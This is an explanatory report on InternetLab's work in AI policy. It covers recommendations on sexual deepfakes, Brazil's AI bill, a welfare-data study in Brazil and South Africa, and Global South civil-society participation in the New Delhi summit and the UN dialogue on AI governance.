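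However, governments can ignore the guidelines, and Chami doubted that better procedure would be enough. Treating companies, officials and campaigners as equals in a discussion does not make them equally powerful, and someone still has to decide between their interests. The most useful remedy may be a modest one that the Greater Internet Freedom consortium proposed, a public record of which recommendations were accepted and which were declined. It would cost little, and organisations like InternetLab could finally see whether their submissions had changed anything. Governments have probably been slow to offer it because it would also oblige them to explain their refusals.

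## What does InternetLab bring to global debates about AI?

InternetLab's main contribution to AI debates is research on how the technology affects people in Brazil. In 2026 it published recommendations on sexual deepfakes, and it is studying welfare data in Brazil and South Africa with an African think tank. It has published much less in its own name about global AI governance, where it appears mainly as a member of the Global South Alliance. Other members wrote the alliance's best-known texts.

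### Sexual deepfakes of women and girls

In early April 2026 InternetLab published a technical note on how Brazil could combat online violence against women and girls, including sexual deepfakes made without the person's consent. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI. The note's evidence, as described in Global Voices' *A warning on how AI and deepfakes can become an ’excessive risk‘* (2026), comes from press reports and other people's research, so the note is a policy analysis rather than a new survey.

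Several of the Brazilian cases happened in schools. In November 2023 parents in Rio de Janeiro told the police that teenagers were making and sharing AI-generated nudes of their classmates. Another group of teenagers came under suspicion in the state of Bahia in September 2024. In Mato Grosso, students faced expulsion after they shared AI images of a teacher and other students in pornography communities on social media.

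InternetLab cited research by Security Hero, which found that 98% of deepfake videos online were sexually explicit and that 99% of the people targeted in them were women. Security Hero also reported a 464% increase in sexual deepfakes between 2022 and 2023. These figures are good evidence that the harm falls mostly on women, but much weaker evidence of how common it is in Brazil, because they cover videos worldwide, stop in 2023, and leave out still images like those in the school cases. A collection of cases published the same month by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026), not InternetLab, comes closer, with a survey that identified 173 victims of sexual deepfakes in schools.

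InternetLab made four main recommendations:

- Brazil should treat non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an "excessive risk" and prohibit them.
- Companies should build in safeguards from the start of a project, an approach called safety by design.
- The law should set out what platforms and AI agents are responsible for.
- Schools should have curriculum guidelines on digital literacy, covering how algorithms, platforms and AI tools work.

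InternetLab was more cautious about criminal law. Brazilian legislators have proposed a growing number of bills to criminalise misogynistic behaviour. InternetLab considered these bills an important step but warned that relying mainly on punishment could get in the way of preventing abuse and helping victims. The school cases support this warning, since many of the suspects were teenagers and classmates have usually seen the images by the time the police are involved.

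Clarice Tavares, who co-wrote the note, told Global Voices that Grok, the AI built into the social network X, had made the problem impossible to ignore. The same company provided both the tool for making the images and the network where they spread. But she thought the problem went well beyond Grok.

The ban would be easiest to apply to apps that exist only to "undress" people in photographs. A general image generator has many lawful uses, so safety by design matters more there, which means the company has to stop its model from producing these images. Neither measure does much about software that people run on their own computers, which is a good reason to also give duties to the platforms where the images circulate.

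Brazil's Supreme Court had already moved in that direction in 2025, when it found Article 19 of the Marco Civil partly unconstitutional. The article generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they ignored a court order to remove them. Tavares said it would take time to see how the ruling works in practice, and she wanted a legal definition of misogyny to help apply it.

### Brazil's AI bill

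"Excessive risk" is also a category in Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's proposed general law on AI. The bill would ban systems in this category and allow "high-risk" systems subject to extra duties. If the law classified deepfake tools as only high-risk, companies could keep offering them as long as they met those duties.

Some critics worry about the burden on business. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less so if the text stays as it is. CGI.br partly answers this concern by pointing out that systems outside the two risk categories would have only light duties, such as informing people about their interaction with the system, and that other laws already require some of these. The bill also provides for simpler obligations for startups, small companies and research institutions, even when their systems are high-risk.

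The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2024, and the government has since added a companion bill to create a national system for AI regulation. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported on 9 June that Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, wanted an agreement with the Senate before a vote. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still working on the Chamber's report on the bill, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026). Companies still had no general AI law to follow, but the electoral court had imposed strict requirements for the campaign.

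InternetLab's clearest position on the bill's subject is the proposed ban on sexual deepfakes. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants Congress to complete the bill, but that is the coalition's position, not a statement by InternetLab. A federal working group, the Grupo de Trabalho sobre deepfakes, also looked at deepfakes and drew up recommendations for the same bill, with sections on excessive risk and "deepnudes". If Congress adopts a ban, it will be hard to tell how much InternetLab influenced it.

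There is little sign so far that InternetLab has discussed the AI bill abroad. Martins's 2023 talk in Kyoto was about the separate platform bill. Tavares's interview did bring the deepfake recommendations to an English-speaking audience. Foreign legislators could use them even if the AI bill fails, because AI tools and social networks work much the same way everywhere.

### Following welfare data in Brazil and South Africa

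Secaf's *Bridging Policy and Research Gaps for a Just and Democratic DPI* describes InternetLab's other recent project, on digital public infrastructure. It is a two-year project with Research ICT Africa, a think tank that studies digital inequality in Africa. The researchers are looking at the data that the Brazilian and South African governments use to run social programmes. They start from the idea that a system can work well technically and still harm people, particularly when nobody outside can see how it shares data or who is responsible for it.

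The researchers' method is to map the institutions and laws involved, then trace "data journeys", which follow information through the system from the citizen's side.

A hypothetical case shows why both parts are useful. Suppose a woman is refused a benefit because another agency's database still lists a job she has lost. The institutional map would show which agencies hold her records, what allows them to share data, and who is supposed to correct mistakes. The data journey would trace her record from what she told the first agency to the point where the old information came in. Researchers might find that every database had worked as intended but that no agency was responsible for fixing the error.

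Secaf does not mention AI or automated decisions. In the made-up case, AI might be involved if software predicted which claims were fraudulent, but a simple rule in an ordinary database could produce the same refusal. The project is therefore only indirectly about AI. It could still be useful groundwork, because anyone who wants to audit an automated welfare decision needs to know where the data came from.

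InternetLab had already traced data through a single programme in its 2022 study of Brazil's emergency benefit with Derechos Digitales. The new project compares two countries. If people in both run into the same problem, one badly run agency is less likely to be the cause. The researchers would also need figures from the agencies, because a small number of journeys cannot show how many people are affected. The project is at an early stage, with first versions of the journey maps and a preview of an interactive tool for showing how governments share data.

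### How the Global South Alliance developed

InternetLab lists several AI-related networks among its memberships, including UNESCO's network of civil society organisations and academics on AI ethics and policy, and the Aliança por Algoritmos Inclusivos (Alliance for Inclusive Algorithms). It does not say when it joined them or what it does there. Far more information is available about its involvement in the Global South Alliance, although it was not one of the founders.

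Five organisations wrote the alliance's 2023 submission on the Global Digital Compact: Data Privacy Brasil, the Aapti Institute in India, InternetBolivia, KICTANet in Kenya and Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria. Each drafted the section it knew most about and reviewed a section drafted by an organisation on another continent.

The Southern Alliance, as the group then called itself, wanted governments to recognise the inequality between countries that collect data and countries whose people supply it. Its more specific AI proposals included:

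- a public, searchable database of high-risk AI systems;
- human rights impact assessments, with public participation;
- a right to an explanation and a review when an automated decision affects someone's human rights;
- a ban on social scoring that restricts access to social rights;
- exceptions to trade agreements that protect source code and algorithms.

The trade proposal is the least obvious of these, and perhaps the most useful. A government that promises in a trade deal to protect companies' source code may be unable to inspect an algorithm used on its own citizens. Even if digital rights groups secure a good AI law, a trade negotiation run by a different ministry could remove much of its effect.

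The Global South Alliance's *Position on the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future* (2024) records that the alliance had grown to 13 members by May 2024. Derechos Digitales and Research ICT Africa were members by then, but InternetLab was not. Another 13 organisations joined later, apparently in 2025, bringing the total to 26. InternetLab may have been among them, but it had no part as a member in the 2023 submission or the 2024 position paper.

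### The India AI Impact Summit

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first held in the Global South. Before the summit, the Global South Alliance wrote to ask for a stronger and more formal role for civil society. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI Governance* reports that the organisers did not take up the alliance's recommendations.

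Data Privacy Brasil sits on the alliance's steering committee and wrote the fullest insider accounts of the summit. These accounts do not mention InternetLab, so they are evidence of a leading member's views rather than InternetLab's.

Its main complaint was that governments and large technology companies dominated the event. Google promised $15 billion for AI infrastructure and Microsoft $17.5 billion. The summit gave civil society groups no formal way to influence the final declaration, which contained no binding commitments. The declaration even left out the results of the summit's working groups, including one on security that Brazil and Japan co-chaired.

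Some local NGOs did get a place on the official programme. Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting* presents this as a limited gain, since organisations do not want to be there just to fill a "Global South quota". Some groups were also afraid to publish open letters or complain about the process in case it affected their visas. If so, the public criticism of the summit probably understates how unhappy participants were.

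Data Privacy Brasil also objected to how officials talked about AI safety. It thought the Indian government treated harm from AI mainly as accidents and technical faults, and relied too much on technical standards and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI systems. That approach leaves out deliberate misuse, as well as harms that come from who owns the technology and who does the work behind it. Testing a model will not reveal whether the people who labelled its training data were treated fairly, so governments also need data protection and labour law. Those laws can't replace testing, because they don't show whether a model is dangerous.

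### Three minutes each at the UN

The alliance saw more promise in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, because every country has a place at the UN. The first session was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Data Privacy Brasil planned to attend and had agreed on shared priorities with the Global South Alliance.

The online consultations beforehand did not go smoothly. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Participation Challenge Facing the UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that more than 600 people registered for one and about 300 took part in another. Each speaker had three minutes. At the consultation on 12 May, many people who had registered and were ready to speak never appeared on the list of speakers. The organisers had not published any criteria for choosing speakers.

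The time limit is hard to avoid, since the meeting would have lasted 30 hours if 600 people had each spoken for three minutes. Data Privacy Brasil accepted that the UN could not hear everyone and concentrated on how it chose speakers. It wanted the organisers to publish criteria that took account of region, gender and type of organisation, and to give priority to joint statements from coalitions.

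Publishing the criteria is the easier request to defend. It would cost the UN almost nothing, and people who were left out could at least see why. Giving priority to coalitions would save time, but it would also favour groups that already belong to a network. Data Privacy Brasil, which belongs to three coalitions working on the Dialogue, would benefit from the change it proposed. A small organisation with an unusual view and no allies might find it even harder to get a turn.

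### Is there a shared Global South perspective?

The New Delhi summit challenged the idea that Global South countries want the same things from AI governance. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit* compares what Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said there with the approach of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Lula called for regulation based on rights, clearer obligations for companies and a central role for the UN. He said that when a few people control algorithms and digital infrastructure, "it is not innovation but domination".

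Modi put much more weight on investment and training. His government treated large technology companies as a base on which Indian businesses could build new services. Indian companies also promised large investments, including $109.8 billion over seven years from Reliance and its telecoms arm Jio. Modi also talked about safety, asking for AI to be a "glass door" instead of a black box, and India wanted AI training to respect countries' control over their data.

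Data Privacy Brasil argued that the two approaches are compatible, because companies also benefit from predictable rules and there is no evidence that protecting rights necessarily holds back innovation. This is partly true, since a country can build data centres and regulate AI at the same time. But governments still have to choose when the two conflict, for example over whether to attach strict conditions to a tax break when a company could get one elsewhere. India has a large domestic market and a lot of investment to protect, so its government has good reasons to be wary of rules that might drive companies away.

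The contrast was also partly rhetorical. When Lula called in New Delhi for rights-based regulation, Brazil's own AI bill was still waiting in the Chamber of Deputies, so Brazil could not yet offer India a working law as an example.

The alliance's members, however, are NGOs, and they can agree when their governments do not. The Aapti Institute sits on the steering committee alongside Data Privacy Brasil. Members share practical problems, such as getting visas, relying on foreign companies' infrastructure, and having to comment on rules that others have drafted. These are reasonable grounds for working together, even if Brazil and India have different industrial policies.

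Speaking jointly also gets members noticed. When the founders sent their 2023 submission, the UN's website listed no other contributions from Latin America or Asia. An organisation worried about its visas may also find it safer to sign a letter with 25 others than to publish one alone.

However, a joint statement leaves little room for disagreement. If 26 members split a three-minute slot, each would have about seven seconds. Members are likely to settle on broad requests such as transparency and participation, and leave out harder questions, like how much regulation a country should accept in exchange for investment.

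The alliance seems to understand this. In 2024 it said that it did not aim to be a formal coalition representing the Global South. The six organisations behind its position paper gave their names and made clear that they did not speak for every member. UN officials who want to hear from more coalitions could ask them to list who wrote each joint statement, who signed it, and where the members disagreed.
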